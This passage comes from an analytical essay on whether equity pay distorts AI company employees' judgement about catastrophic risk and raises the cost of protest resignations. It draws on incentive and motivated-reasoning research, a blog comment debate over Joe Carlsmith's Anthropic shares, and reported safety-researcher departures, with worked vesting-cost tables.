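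The result about larger stakes is harder to apply. Fahlenbrach and Stulz could compare banks because the banks had already suffered losses and investors had marked down their shares. No AI catastrophe has yet caused such losses at an AI company, so nobody can check whether the companies whose leaders own the most stock took the worst risks. A high share price in the meantime is poor evidence of safety. Shares in Bear Stearns and Lehman quadrupled between January 2000 and January 2007, before the financial crisis.

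The banking evidence also covers very few people at each company. Fahlenbrach and Stulz found no link between a bank's performance and the stakes of its four best-paid executives below the chief executive. That fits the earlier calculation that a holding matters more when its owner has more influence over the decision. It also gives little reason to expect a measurable effect from an ordinary engineer's shares.

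### Workplace violations

*CEO Risk Taking Equity Incentives and Workplace Misconduct* (Chircop, Tarsalewska and Trzeciakiewicz, 2024) separates two incentives that options create. "Delta" is how much a chief executive's wealth rises when the share price rises. "Vega" is how much that wealth rises when the share price becomes more volatile. Ordinary shares have high delta but almost no vega, while an option with an exercise price near the current share price is high in both.

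The sample covered 1,916 American companies from 2000 to 2018, with official records of penalties for breaking safety and labour laws. A one-standard-deviation increase in vega was associated with 6.7% more violations and 5.5% higher penalties. The average company had 0.4 violations a year, so the increase amounts to roughly one extra violation per company every 37 years. Delta had no significant link with violations.

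To get closer to cause and effect, Chircop and colleagues used an accounting rule that took effect in 2005 and made companies count the cost of options against their profits. Many companies then granted fewer options. Violations fell at companies that had used options heavily, compared with companies that had used few. The link with vega was also stronger where companies had cut discretionary spending or laid off many workers, and weaker where directors sat on fewer other boards.

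The accounting rule is a better test than a simple comparison, but heavy users of options may have differed from other companies in ways that also changed after 2005. Companies do not report safety spending separately, so the measure of it was crude. Other research on the same rule has had mixed results. Chircop and colleagues cite a 2012 study by Hayes, Lemmon and Qiu, which found little evidence that companies moved to safer investments after they cut back on options.

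A more recent study weakens the case further. In *The link between executive remuneration incentives and regulatory noncompliance* (2026), Bouwmeester and Matthaei looked at American companies that regulators had fined at least once since 2000. Companies received more fines when equity made up more of their executives' pay. But the estimated effect fell by about four fifths, and was no longer statistically significant, once they accounted for changes that affected all companies in a given year. Equity pay and fines may just have risen over the same period. They argue that this adjustment could hide a real effect because equity pay followed such a strong trend.

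They also report that raising the equity share from 40% to 48% is associated with 16.5% more fines, but their published coefficient implies an increase of only about 3%.

For AI companies, the distinction between vega and delta probably matters more than the exact percentages. Most options held by Anthropic's staff behave almost like shares, so they have little vega. If Chircop and colleagues are right, recent options and awards tied to a valuation target are the main concern, especially when senior executives hold them.

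Pressure from investors can have similar effects whatever form the pay takes. Research reported by New Equipment Digest found higher injury rates at companies that only just met or beat analysts' profit forecasts, apparently because managers had cut spending on things like training and oversight. Managers at a listed AI company could also trim a safety team's budget before the end of a quarter.

### Shares for ordinary employees

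By contrast, Chen, Ofosu and colleagues (2025), in *Rank-and-File Employee Stock Options and Workplace Safety*, found that companies had fewer work-related injuries when they gave options to staff below executive level. The effect was stronger where workers could easily change jobs and where they could more easily leave the effort to colleagues. The researchers think options keep experienced people at the company and encourage them to cooperate. They ruled out the explanation that staff with options were merely less willing to report safety problems.

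This study also used the 2005 accounting rule. The rule made options for executives and ordinary staff more expensive at once, and many companies presumably cut both. It is therefore hard to be sure that either study isolated the effect it was designed to measure, although one measured official violations and the other measured injuries.

Research on employee stock ownership plans, which hold company shares for workers' retirement, is consistent with Chen and colleagues' findings. Blasi testified to the US Senate that workplaces with these plans did 9% to 13% better on a safety measure in federal data for 2016 to 2019. Companies that adopt the plans may be better run to begin with, which could explain the difference. Preliminary findings from the Institute for the Study of Employee Ownership and Profit Sharing (2024) partly address this concern by comparing workplaces before and after adoption.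 Injuries and illnesses fell about two years after a workplace adopted a plan.

The kind of incentive may also matter for managers. A 2022 conference paper, *Workplace Safety Incentives, Board Risk Oversight, and Employee Safety*, found fewer injuries where managers' equity was more sensitive to the share price, and more injuries where their bonuses depended more on performance. Shares may encourage managers to think longer term, while a yearly bonus rewards them for that year's savings.

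These results are harder to apply to AI because factory workers who prevent accidents protect themselves and the people beside them. Their employers also have a financial reason to prevent injuries. *Financing Constraints and Workplace Safety* found that a company's value falls substantially as its injury rate rises. But most of the people a dangerous AI model could hurt neither work for the company nor own its shares. Equity might still help by keeping experienced safety staff in their jobs, but it would also keep the staff who speed up model development. There seems to be no comparable study of whether giving shares to ordinary staff reduces harm to customers or the public.

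## Whether money bends judgement without the person noticing

The studies of drug makers and banks recorded what companies did, which leaves open what their executives believed. An executive who cuts testing may know the danger and accept it for the money, or she may sincerely think the product is safe. Critics of equity pay at AI companies worry mostly about sincere belief. Their argument has four premises:

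1. Staff have a large financial interest in one answer, namely that the company can safely press on.
2. The evidence about AI risk is ambiguous.
3. People with an interest in an answer read ambiguous evidence in its favour.
4. They do not notice that they are doing this, so they do not correct for it.

If all four are true, honest employees will underestimate the danger. Psychologists call this motivated reasoning, in which people weigh evidence in favour of the conclusion they want, usually without noticing.

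An employee who knowingly trades safety for money has an accurate idea of the risk and keeps quiet about it. She would give her real estimate if someone paid her for accuracy and promised secrecy. An employee whose judgement has shifted through motivated reasoning would give the same low estimate in private as in public, because she believes it. Fines may deter the first employee, but they do little to change what the second believes.

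The two problems may also affect different people. The earlier calculation multiplied each person's loss by her chance of changing the decision, which makes sense for someone making a deliberate trade-off. But motivated reasoning does not require any influence over the decision. An engineer with $44 million in shares may want to believe that her employer is careful even if nobody asks her opinion, and being wrong has little effect on her when nothing depends on what she believes. The bias could therefore be common among ordinary staff, although it does the most harm among the people who decide.

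The size of the holdings supports the premise about financial interest, and few people dispute that the evidence is ambiguous. Researchers who study AI full time give chances of catastrophe that range from below 1% to well above 50%. But a model's failure on a test with a pass mark fixed in advance is harder to explain away than a forecast about a system nobody has built. The other two premises, that people read ambiguous evidence unevenly and that they don't notice doing so, are psychological claims that experiments can test.

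### Bargaining over a road accident

In the best-known experiments, pairs of people read the same 27 pages about a collision between a motorcycle and a car. One played the motorcyclist, who was suing for $100,000, and the other played the driver. Before bargaining, each guessed the amount awarded by a real judge who had read the same pages, and a close guess earned money or course credit. On average, plaintiffs guessed almost twice as much as defendants (Babcock, Loewenstein and Issacharoff, 1997, *Creating Convergence*).

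*Biased Judgments of Fairness in Bargaining* (1995) tested whether the role itself caused the gap. Some participants learned which side they were on before reading the evidence, and others only afterwards. Among pairs who knew first, 28% failed to settle, compared with 6% of those who found out later. Both groups had the same incentives once bargaining began, so the difference had to come from how they had read the evidence.

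In the 1997 experiment, Babcock and colleagues tried to remove the bias by asking half of 49 pairs of business students to list the weaknesses in their own case before negotiating. Of those pairs, 4% failed to settle, against 35% of the rest, and the average gap between the two sides' guesses fell from about $21,800 to $4,700. In earlier work, telling people about the bias had made no difference. They expected their opponent to show it but seemed to think they were immune.

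*Explaining Bargaining Impasse* (Babcock and Loewenstein, 1997) also reported a self-serving bias among Pennsylvania teachers' unions and school boards negotiating real contracts.

In *Biased judgements of fairness in bargaining*, Hippel and Hoeppner (2019) repeated the 1995 experiment on computers. Pairs again settled less often when they knew their roles first, but the effect was much smaller, and a statistical analysis combining the old and new evidence favoured no effect. Hippel and Hoeppner still count their replication as successful. The replication supports the direction of the original effect but gives little reason to trust its size.

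Some related research has held up less well. A 2012 paper reported that people fill in forms more honestly if they sign at the top. Its authors failed to replicate the result in 2020, and the journal retracted the paper in 2021, after outside researchers found signs of fabricated data in one experiment.

### Auditors and hired agents

Auditors check a company's accounts, but the company pays them, so their position resembles that of a safety tester who owns her employer's shares. *Conflicts of Interest and the Case of Auditor Independence* (Moore, Tetlock and colleagues, 2006) calls the gradual effect of such conflicts "moral seduction" and argues that professionals are often unaware of how much it has affected them.

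In *Conflict of interest and the intrusion of bias*, Moore, Tanlu and Bazerman (2010) tested this on 139 auditors from one of the four largest accounting firms. Each auditor read five invented cases in which the accounting rules gave no clear answer. Half imagined that the company had hired them, and the other half imagined that they worked for an outside investor. Those who imagined working for the company approved its accounts 29% of the time, compared with 21% for the others. The auditors had reason to be on their guard, because the consent form was titled "Auditor independence and bias" and all of them had recently come from Arthur Andersen, a firm that shut down after a criminal conviction.

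A second experiment by Moore and colleagues tested private belief directly. Members of the public acted as agents for the buyer or the seller of an invented company. After advising their clients, the agents gave the experimenters a confidential valuation and earned an extra $3 if it was close to one by a panel of experts. An agent who was only pretending to favour her client would then have dropped the pretence. But sellers' agents still valued the company at $17.6 million on average and buyers' agents at $9.8 million, compared with the experts' $14 million.

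The agents knew that their role had influenced them but didn't know how much. Their estimates of its effect add up to about $1 million of the $7.8 million gap between the two sides. This supports a weaker version of the fourth premise, in which people notice some of the bias but correct for too little of it.

The experiment gives less support to the claim that money causes the bias. Some agents earned a fixed fee, some a share of their client's gains, and some the chance of future business. The form of pay had no significant effect on their private valuations, and even agents on a fixed fee gave valuations that favoured their client. But the experiment had only 56 agents in six groups, so it could easily have missed a moderate effect.

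Other work on professional roles has found similar results. *More Than a Feelin'*, a law journal article on settlement decisions, reports that psychological experts who believed the prosecution had hired them gave criminal defendants higher risk scores. It also reports that law students in mock appeals came to think the evidence strongly favoured their side, although the researchers had assigned the sides at random.

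*Bribing the Self* (Gneezy, Saccardo and colleagues, 2020) comes closer to isolating the effect of money. Participants recommended one of two investments to another person and earned a bonus for recommending a particular one. Some learned about the bonus before examining the investments, and others only afterwards. Both groups could knowingly give bad advice for the money, but those who learned about the bonus first were more likely to recommend the investment that earned it. The likely reason is that they could talk themselves into preferring that investment, while the others had already formed an opinion.

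### From a few dollars to millions

The accuracy bonus in the experiments was $3, while a share grant can be worth millions. A bigger reward for accuracy might make people more careful, but a bigger stake in one answer might strengthen their wish to believe it. Equity at AI companies mainly increases the stake in one answer, since a researcher's pay doesn't normally depend on how accurately she forecasts a catastrophe. The experiments also lasted only minutes or hours, whereas an employee has years to get used to a convenient view, though evidence that proves her wrong could also emerge in that time.

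Elizabeth Loftus and her colleagues tested judgement where the stakes were real, surveying 481 American lawyers about the outcomes they expected in their own cases, according to UC Irvine. The published study, *Insightful or Wishful* (2010), found that the lawyers were overconfident and that those with more experience were no better at forecasting. Some of them had first listed reasons why they might fail, as the business students had listed the weaknesses in their case, but this did not improve their predictions. However, lawyers choose which cases to take, so some may have been optimistic about a case before they stood to earn a fee from it.

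### The exchange over Joe Carlsmith's equity

The most detailed public argument about equity and judgement at an AI company took place in the comments on *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic* (Carlsmith, 2025), a blog post from November 2025. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith was leaving Open Philanthropy, a large funder of AI safety work, to help Anthropic decide what character and values Claude should have. In the post, he put the chance that technology like Anthropic's would destroy humanity's future in double digits, and wrote that no private company should be able to impose such a risk. He also worried that the company might be an echo chamber and that equity could make him less willing to push for things that would hurt it commercially. He planned to manage his finances so that he could leave, or the shares could fall, without causing him hardship.

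A reader, Adam Scholl, asked why Carlsmith would take the equity at all. Scholl argued that someone who evaluates Claude's character should make sure he will not lose a fortune if he concludes that further training or release is unsafe. Carlsmith already owned shares in other companies exposed to AI, and Scholl thought that people who influence risk assessments should ideally sell those too. But he considered a stake in one's own employer much worse, because staff have far more influence over its value.

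Carlsmith agreed that equity creates a real conflict of interest. He said it could bias what people believe, or give shareholders a plain reason to prefer something that is bad for the world. He accepted the equity for now but said he might give it up later. The money could fund donations and his own projects, give him security and help his family, and he said he cared about the selfish reasons as well as the altruistic ones. He also said that a salary can make people reluctant to cause trouble.

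He was unsure what the general rule should be. If safety staff alone refused equity and got nothing in its place, safety jobs would pay far less than jobs building more capable models, and some good researchers would choose those jobs instead. That is a good argument against expecting individuals to give up equity, but it doesn't apply if the company makes up the difference in cash.

Carlsmith's plan to reconsider later has a weakness that follows from his own account. By then he will have spent months or years inside Anthropic and, given how fast its valuation rose, may have much more to lose. The plan would depend less on his later judgement if he specified in advance what would make him give up the shares. However, he published his views on AI risk at length before he joined. As with the advisers who examined the investments before hearing of the bonus, this may protect the opinions he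 had already formed. It also lets outsiders see whether those opinions drift, but it doesn't protect his judgement of new evidence.

#### Friends, status and city

Another Anthropic employee replied to Scholl that equity hardly affected their decisions. They said they never thought about their shares when arguing internally for things that would cost the company money, and that they would work much harder to reduce their taxes if money drove their decisions. They had pledged half of their shares to charity, which gave them an altruistic reason to want Anthropic to succeed. They thought refusing the shares would barely weaken that reason, because colleagues had promised far larger sums to similar causes.

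The employee listed several possible sources of bias in their own views: their social circle, a stable, high-status job, the fear of hurting people's feelings and the pleasure of being an insider. They guessed that living in Berkeley or San Francisco shapes a person's views on AI at least ten times as much as equity does.

A commenter answered that people are not aware of everything that influences them, so never thinking about the money is weak evidence that it has no effect. The experiments with hired agents support this, since the agents noticed only a small part of their bias. The employee accepted that outsiders had no reason to take their word for it and pointed to their other arguments. The point about taxes is better evidence because it concerns behaviour, but plenty of people who want more money also put off tax planning.

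Because colleagues have made charitable pledges, an employee who refuses shares still has a charitable interest in the company's success. This point does not cover the money that staff mean to keep. The pledges also imply that many employees hope the company will do well, and a shared bias is harder for colleagues to catch.

Some evidence supports the view that social pressure matters more than money. In experiments by Moore and colleagues, taking a side shifted private judgements, but the form of pay had no measurable effect. In a third experiment, having some agents spend a few minutes getting to know their client had no significant effect either, so being on a side seems to have been enough to shift judgement. Nobody has measured the effects of social pressure and money at an AI company, so the employee's "ten times" is only a guess.

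Social pressure and equity are also hard to separate. When nearly all of a person's colleagues are millionaires because of the same stock, the money may influence even someone who owns none of it, through those colleagues' opinions. Social pressure need not favour speed, though. Many people in Berkeley think AI companies are reckless, and one commenter noted that pessimists can be swayed by their friends too.

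The same commenter accepted that friends and colleagues probably distort judgement more than equity does, and concluded that a person should refuse the equity and plan for the social pressure too. This is the better inference, because a large bias is no reason to ignore a smaller one, especially one that is easier to remove, and an employee can decline shares more easily than she can replace her friends. How much money she should give up to avoid the bias depends on her influence, which is why another commenter cared more about Carlsmith's equity than the other employee's.

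Someone else wondered whether a man whose judgement could be swayed by equity was right for the job. The reply was that it will seldom be obvious that human survival depends on a particular decision, and that even honourable people rationalise when the facts are unclear. Screening for good character would therefore not solve the problem.

One argument for keeping the shares was that an employee who asks colleagues to accept a loss may be more persuasive if she'd lose money too. The commenter who raised this thought it worked only inside the company. Outsiders can't easily tell what is good for the business, and many already believe that companies talk about extinction to make their products sound impressive.

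### Responsible staff in an irresponsible company

A company can also underestimate a danger without anyone's judgement changing after they join. *Irresponsible Companies Can Be Made of Responsible Employees*, an essay posted on an online forum, begins with a company that must choose between a 10% chance of destroying the world and a certain loss of a fifth of its market share. A company that cared only about money would treat the end of the world as no worse than bankruptcy, and might accept the risk. The essay describes how a company could make that choice even if every employee would be horrified by it.

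A company's staff can underestimate risk because of who chooses to join. Suppose the true risk is 10% and a thousand candidates make honest guesses spread evenly between 0% and 20%, so that their average is right. If only those who guess below 5% are willing to join, the company gets 250 employees who put the risk at 2.5% on average. Money has not distorted their reasoning, and cancelling their shares would not change their estimates.

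Dissent can also fail. If the company replaces anyone who objects, each employee may expect that she would lose her job by objecting and change nothing, even when most of her colleagues privately agree with her. Or three teams may each know one of three facts that together reveal the danger, but never share them. The essay presents these as possibilities, without saying how common they are, and stresses that nobody has to plan any of it.

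An OpenAI employee who posts as leogao replied that selection at the company was "very real". Many people who fear extinction refuse to join, and some who join leave under the stress. He thought that most of his colleagues did not take the risk of extinction seriously, and that secrecy between teams was not a major reason. Work obviously useful to the company earned promotions and resources, which pushed safety researchers towards problems in current products. He also guessed that many senior people no longer worked for the money, because very able people who cared mainly about money tended to quit after a few years. These are one insider's impressions, but they suggest that a survey of long-serving staff could understate the effect of pay by missing people who had already made their money and left.

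Another commenter said that employees at several AI companies think their own company must stay in business because it would use its power better than whoever replaced it. This belief could come from either selection or motivated reasoning. Carlsmith held a version of it when he joined Anthropic. It may be true of one company, but it is suspicious that staff at several competing companies believe it about their own.

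### Telling bias from prior belief

An employee who thinks the risk is low may have thought so before anyone offered her shares. Critics therefore can't prove bias by showing that AI company staff worry less than outsiders. Bias also remains possible when staff say they have always held the same view. Several comparisons could help show whether equity changed their views or they already held them, but nobody appears to have published one.

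| Comparison | If equity changes judgement | If people joined with their beliefs |
|---|---|---|
| The same people before a job offer and two years after joining | Their worry falls more than that of similar people who turned the job down | The gap exists before the offer and stays about the same |
| Staff hired shortly before and shortly after a jump in the share price | Those with larger holdings worry less | The two groups worry equally |
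| The same safety report, labelled at random as their own company's or a rival's | Staff are more lenient towards their own company | Staff are equally relaxed about both |

Comparing staff hired just before and just after a jump in the share price comes closest to a fair experiment. If a funding round doubles the price, an engineer hired a month before it owns twice as many shares as one hired just after it on a grant of the same dollar value. The two probably joined with similar beliefs, so if their beliefs later differed, that would suggest the money was the cause. A company could test this with an anonymous survey, but outsiders would have to handle the answers because staff might not admit their doubts to their employer.

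The labelled report would be the easiest to arrange, and it closely follows the auditor experiment. It could not separate the effect of money from that of loyalty, because both would make people lenient towards their own company. To separate them, researchers would also need to know how many shares each person owned and whether people with more shares were more lenient.

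## What it costs to resign in protest

An employee who concludes that her company is being reckless can argue her case inside or leave. A protest resignation means leaving because of the company's conduct, usually with a public statement of the reason. Equity pay can make this very expensive:

An employee who resigns in protest gives up her unvested equity and the future grants she would have received. She may also lose vested options or have to pay to keep them. The cost of leaving is the sum of these losses, minus whatever her next job pays above her current salary.

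If the next job pays less than her current one, the last item adds to the cost.

Vested options make resigning expensive mainly at private companies. To keep their value, an employee who resigns usually has 90 days to pay the exercise price, and often income tax on the paper gain, for shares she may not be able to sell for years. If she had stayed, she would still have owed tax eventually, but she could have waited to exercise until she could sell the shares.

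The engineer from the earlier example has 48,000 options at an exercise price of $10, vesting over four years with a one-year cliff. To isolate the effect of timing, we assume that the company stays private, the share price stays at $40 and she has sold nothing. She expects another grant worth $480,000 if she stays. Her next job, at a charity, pays the same salary but offers no shares, and her tax rate is 40%.

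| Leaves after | Unvested options | Vested options | Cash needed to keep vested options | Cost if she finds the cash | Cost if she cannot |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 11 months, before the cliff | $1,440,000 | $0 | $0 | $1,920,000 | $1,920,000 |
| 24 months, halfway | $720,000 | $720,000 | $528,000 | $1,200,000 | $1,920,000 |
| 48 months, fully vested | $0 | $1,440,000 | $1,056,000 | $480,000 | $1,920,000 |

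Vesting reduces what an employee loses by resigning only if she can afford to exercise her options. If she can't, she loses as much by leaving after four years as after eleven months. A stock market listing largely solves this problem, because once the lock-up allows it, she can sell some of the shares to pay for the rest.

The figures for an early exit overstate the loss, because most of the $1.92 million is pay for work she has not done yet, and she can spend those years doing something else. If a competitor offered her $1 million in new shares, she would gain $520,000 by moving after four years. Someone who resigns in protest may therefore lose nothing by joining a rival, but would bear the whole cost by leaving the industry.

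### Shorter cliffs and retention grants

OpenAI removed its vesting cliff in December 2025, so new employees who leave early forfeit less equity. The Wall Street Journal reported that the company wanted new staff to take risks without fearing dismissal before they received any equity, and that xAI had made a similar change that summer. Removing the cliff also helps new employees who want to object to something.

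Retention grants, extra awards meant to keep existing staff, raise the cost of resigning. In August 2025, as competitors tried to hire its researchers, OpenAI promised special awards to about 1,000 technical staff, The Verge reported. The awards ranged from hundreds of thousands of dollars to millions, to be paid over two years.

Suppose the engineer's company removes its cliff and gives her the $480,000 grant at the end of her second year, vesting over the next four years. The table shows how much equity she would forfeit by leaving if the share price were still $40.

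| Months since hiring | One-year cliff, no further grant | No cliff, further grant after 24 months |
|---|---|---|
| 11 | $1,440,000 | $1,110,000 |
| 24 | $720,000 | $1,200,000 |
| 36 | $360,000 | $720,000 |
| 48 | $0 | $240,000 |

Without the cliff, she keeps $330,000 in equity if she leaves after eleven months. But with the new grant, she forfeits two thirds more if she leaves at two years, and she still forfeits some equity if she leaves after four.

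### Jacob Coxon's resignation

On 8 September 2026, Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and accused both it and OpenAI of "gambling with our lives". Coxon, then 27, worked on pretraining, the stage in which an AI model learns from vast quantities of data. According to The Straits Times' *‘They’re playing with our lives’* (2026), he had spent three years at the two companies and had moved to Anthropic because he considered it more cautious, but was now leaving the industry.

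Coxon said he had been at Anthropic for four months and that employees had to stay for six before any stock vested, Mills reported in *Scoop* (2026). In answer to the suspicion that talk of extinction is marketing, he told her, "I no longer have anything to gain by juicing up Anthropic's valuation".

Nobody appears to have published the size of his grant. If it vested evenly over four years after the six-month cliff, he would have received an eighth of it in early November, shortly before the listing. For a hypothetical grant of $4 million, staying two more months would have earned him $500,000. Under OpenAI's newer rules, he would have left with a twelfth of the grant, about $333,000.

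He still held equity in OpenAI. He criticised OpenAI too, and the slowdown he wanted would probably have lowered the value of that equity, although damage to Anthropic alone might have raised it. The equity matters more to whether he could afford to resign, since OpenAI's generous stock pay may have made it much easier to give up the Anthropic grant.

#### What he alleged

Coxon complained more about the race than about any particular misconduct. Nolan (2026) reported in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are “gambling with our lives”* that Coxon wrote that OpenAI's staff had not fully grasped the stakes, while Anthropic's staff had but believed no one else would act responsibly. He urged other researchers to call for different conditions instead of keeping their heads down.

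He told Mills that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to outlast its competitors, but he worried that pressure to race would eventually force it to cut corners or skip steps in oversight. He also thought that "excessive paranoia" about OpenAI and China sometimes helped people justify pressing ahead. In his view, no company could responsibly build an AI that surpasses humans without government intervention or a coordinated slowdown.

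#### How colleagues replied

Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's research on alignment (making AI systems act as their developers intend), wrote that Coxon was right. He put the chance of AI killing everyone within a decade above 10%, though he considered the risk from current models low. He said the company was trying its best but had no plan yet for aligning superintelligence and was not clearly on track to find one (posts quoted in Stanciuc, 2026, *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*).

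Samuel Marks, another Anthropic researcher, wrote that more senior employees were more concerned. He blamed commercial pressure and fear of less responsible competitors for the decision to keep building. *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that a third colleague, Joe Benton, called Coxon's account "broadly accurate".

These replies complicate the argument about motivated reasoning, because any bias from their shares did not stop Hubinger and Marks from seeing a large danger and saying so in public. It could still have affected their judgement about whether Anthropic should continue despite the danger, which was where they disagreed with Coxon.

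Dario Amodei told CNN that he agreed with Coxon much more than he disagreed. However, paddo pointed out in the blog post *I Agree With Jacob* (2026) that the two wanted different things. Coxon thought a temporary ban on improving AI capabilities might be necessary, while Amodei's plan for slowing down did not include halting training.

#### What critics disputed

Some critics said Coxon had worked at Anthropic for only six weeks. The Daily Caller, cited by paddo, said he started in July. If so, he stayed ten weeks at most, and his first vesting date was about four months away instead of two. He would have left without Anthropic equity on any of these accounts, but a shorter stay would have given him less time to see how the company worked.

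Critics also noticed that the Wall Street Journal had published an exclusive interview 18 minutes before his thread appeared, and that three accounts focused on AI policy shared the thread within 15 minutes. paddo took this as a sign that the timing had been agreed with the press, which is common when someone wants to be heard. Some critics linked the campaign to funding from safety fellowships, a claim paddo found less well supported.

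Others accepted his motives but questioned his choice. Forlini (2026), a reporter at Fortune, complained that he had not told the public what to do about the danger. *Anthropic's Jacob Coxon quits and calls Code Red* (2026), a post on the blog Chat GPT Is Eating the World, suggested he could have done more good by raising his concerns from within. That depends on how much influence a researcher four months into the job would have had. Hubinger and Marks backed him publicly only after he had left.

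### What earlier leavers gave up

Former employees told Nolan (2026, *Inside Anthropic's culture clash*) that Anthropic's seven founders left OpenAI mainly because they thought its leaders did not take safety seriously enough and could not be trusted with such a powerful technology. Some said that personal conflict between Sam Altman and Dario Amodei had also played a role.

There seems to be no public record of how much OpenAI equity Anthropic's founders forfeited. Leaving eventually made them far richer. At the offer price, each founder's Anthropic stake was worth as much as 4% of OpenAI at its October 2025 valuation. They could not have known this when they left, so the outcome does not show that they left for money, though it also does not make their departure a financial sacrifice.

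Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of modern AI, left Google in May 2023 so that he could speak freely about the technology's risks. Google's stock was publicly traded, so he could have sold any vested shares before or after he left. Ilya Sutskever, an OpenAI co-founder, left in May 2024 after disputes over safety and started a competing company. He said in a 2025 deposition that he still had a financial interest in OpenAI.

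Jan Leike, who with Sutskever led OpenAI's work on controlling future AI systems, resigned the same week. He wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products" and joined Anthropic later that month. Steven Adler, an OpenAI safety researcher, left late in 2024 after four years and called the race to AGI a very risky gamble, according to *Another OpenAI researcher quits* (Nolan, 2025).

Mrinank Sharma led a safety research team at Anthropic until February 2026. His resignation letter described constant pressure "to set aside what matters most" (quoted in The Deep Dive's *Anthropic Safety Head Abandons Tech for Poetry, Warns of Global Crises*). Shaya Zarkesh, who had led a team building research infrastructure, quit Anthropic around August. He explained in *A Letter to My Former Colleagues* (Zarkesh, 2026) that he was no longer confident that the world was better off because Anthropic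 existed.

None of these five researchers appears to have published how much they gave up. If their first grants vested over four years, their length of service gives a rough estimate of how much of those grants had not vested.

| Who left | Time at the company | First grant still unvested (estimate) |
|---|---|---|
| Jan Leike, OpenAI, May 2024 | 3 years 4 months | About a sixth |
| Steven Adler, OpenAI, late 2024 | 4 years | Little or none |
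| Mrinank Sharma, Anthropic, February 2026 | 2 years 6 months | About three eighths |
| Shaya Zarkesh, Anthropic, August 2026 | 1 year 10 months | Just over half |
| Jacob Coxon, Anthropic, September 2026 | 4 months | All of it |

Only the last entry is based on what the person himself said about his equity. The estimates also leave out later grants, which could be worth more than the first. Coxon gave up the largest fraction, but Sharma or Zarkesh may have given up more money. They joined when Anthropic's shares were much cheaper, so a grant of the same initial value would have contained many more shares. Leike lost some OpenAI equity but presumably received Anthropic shares, which have since risen enormously in value.

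Daniel Kokotajlo, who left OpenAI in 2024, estimated that he could lose about 85% of his family's net worth, but that estimate concerned vested equity and the terms of an exit agreement.

### Whether wealth makes it easier to leave

Some people expect equity to make resigning easier rather than harder, because staff who have enough money to live on can afford to leave. Losing $1 million halves the wealth of someone with $2 million but takes only 5% from someone with $20 million. On the day Anthropic listed, Palazzolo's *Will Anthropic’s IPO Lead To An Exodus of Anthropic Employees?* raised the possibility that newly rich staff would leave.

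No protest resignation from Anthropic appears to have become public between the listing on 19 November and 5 December, and no one has published a count of departures. Coxon spoke to more than 100 protesters outside Anthropic's headquarters on the day of the listing, but he had left ten weeks earlier. Zarkesh published his letter a week after the listing, about three months after he quit.

Two weeks is too short for a fair test. The lock-up still keeps staff from selling most of their stock, and many employees' grants have barely begun to vest. The investor Paul Kedrosky put median tenure at about nine months, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Workforce Growth Puts Employee Tenure and Culture in Focus* (2026). If he is right and first grants vest over four years, half the staff would forfeit more than four fifths of their first grant if they left now.

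If money has been keeping dissenters from resigning, resignations should rise after each release of locked-up shares, especially among people hired before 2025. But tired employees and those planning to start their own companies would leave at the same time. Researchers would need to know why people left and where they went before treating a rise as evidence of suppressed dissent.

The cases before the listing give mixed evidence. Coxon and Zarkesh both left within three months of an event that would have let them sell shares, so the prospect of the money did not keep them there. Chang (2026) reports in *OpenAI loses safety chief as leadership turnover continues ahead of IPO* that OpenAI lost one of its top safety and policy executives in July 2026 while preparing to list, though an executive's departure is not necessarily a protest. These cases don't show how many others wanted to leave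 but decided to wait.

Unsold shares may also make someone who resigns less willing to speak publicly. A former employee with $10 million in Anthropic shares would lose $1 million if her warning helped to push the price down by 10%, and she could not sell during the lock-up, which also covers former staff. She can keep the shares when she resigns, but they give her a financial reason to resign quietly. Coxon had no Anthropic shares and so did not have this reason.

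### Whether a forfeited fortune makes a warning more believable

Economists call an act a costly signal when people believe it because the person doing it has to sacrifice something. In *Job Market Signaling* (1973), Michael Spence showed that a signal separates two kinds of people only if the sacrifice is smaller, or more worthwhile, for one kind than for the other. Resigning meets this condition if someone who truly fears a catastrophe will give up money that an attention-seeker would rather keep.

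Suppose a company has 1,000 employees who sincerely think it is reckless and 1,000 who would say so only for attention. If resigning cost nothing, 100 of the sincere group and 50 of the others might quit with a public warning, so two thirds of the warnings would be sincere. If it cost $1 million, perhaps 40 sincere employees and 5 attention-seekers would still quit, and 89% of the warnings would be sincere. The public could trust each warning more but would hear 60 fewer sincere ones.

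Removing a vesting cliff lets more new employees afford to resign in protest, but it makes each resignation weaker evidence of serious concern. For a company or a public that wants to hear about problems early, losing 60 honest warnings is surely worse than having each warning count for less.

Coxon's forfeited grant makes it less likely that he was promoting Anthropic's stock, but it is weaker evidence against other motives. His first post had 169 million views within five days, and such fame can lead to jobs, book contracts or political influence. Outsiders don't know the size of the grant or of his OpenAI holding, so they can't tell how much the decision hurt him.

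His sacrifice is also stronger evidence of his sincerity than of the danger, since a person can give up a fortune for a mistaken belief. Lichtenberg makes a similar point about the size of Coxon's audience, citing work by Timur Kuran and Cass Sunstein on how repetition alone can make a claim seem more plausible, whether it is true or false. Leike's warning in 2024 was much the same and had about 6 million views. Outsiders learned more from Hubinger's reply, because it came from the person responsible for the problem and described the state of the company's plans.

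An employee can also give up equity without resigning. The Anthropic employee who answered Adam Scholl had considered committing all of their shares to charity or never taking possession of them. They thought a crisis might be easier to handle if at least one employee was visibly free of bias from equity. Staying would preserve the employee's access to inside information, though they would still depend on the company for a salary and a career.

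#### What staying and silence can show

Zarkesh wrote that few people leave Anthropic. Supporters of the company could take this as a sign that staff approve of it, and critics could attribute it to what staff would lose by leaving. The number of resignations alone cannot show which explanation is right. If 10% of Anthropic's 5,300 staff thought the company reckless and one in 100 of them resigned publicly each year, there would be about five protest resignations a year. There would also be about five if half the staff thought so but only one in 500 of them resigned.

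People can stay while believing the work is unsafe, as Hubinger's estimate shows. Money does not necessarily keep them quiet either, since he and Marks spoke openly and kept their jobs. Some people stay because they believe they can do more good inside. That belief is hard to disprove, and anyone with unvested shares also has a financial reason to hold it.

Zarkesh said he had not realized how motivated his reasoning was until he left. He attributed it to the discomfort of thinking that work he was proud of might be harmful, and to well-meaning colleagues who shared his biases. If he is right, some of those who stay are silent because they do not yet see a reason to leave, and lowering the cost of leaving would not change that.

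## When shares are used to keep staff quiet

Employees who resign forfeit their unvested equity whether or not they then criticise the company. A company that can also cancel vested equity can penalise criticism itself, by letting leavers keep their shares only if they stay quiet.

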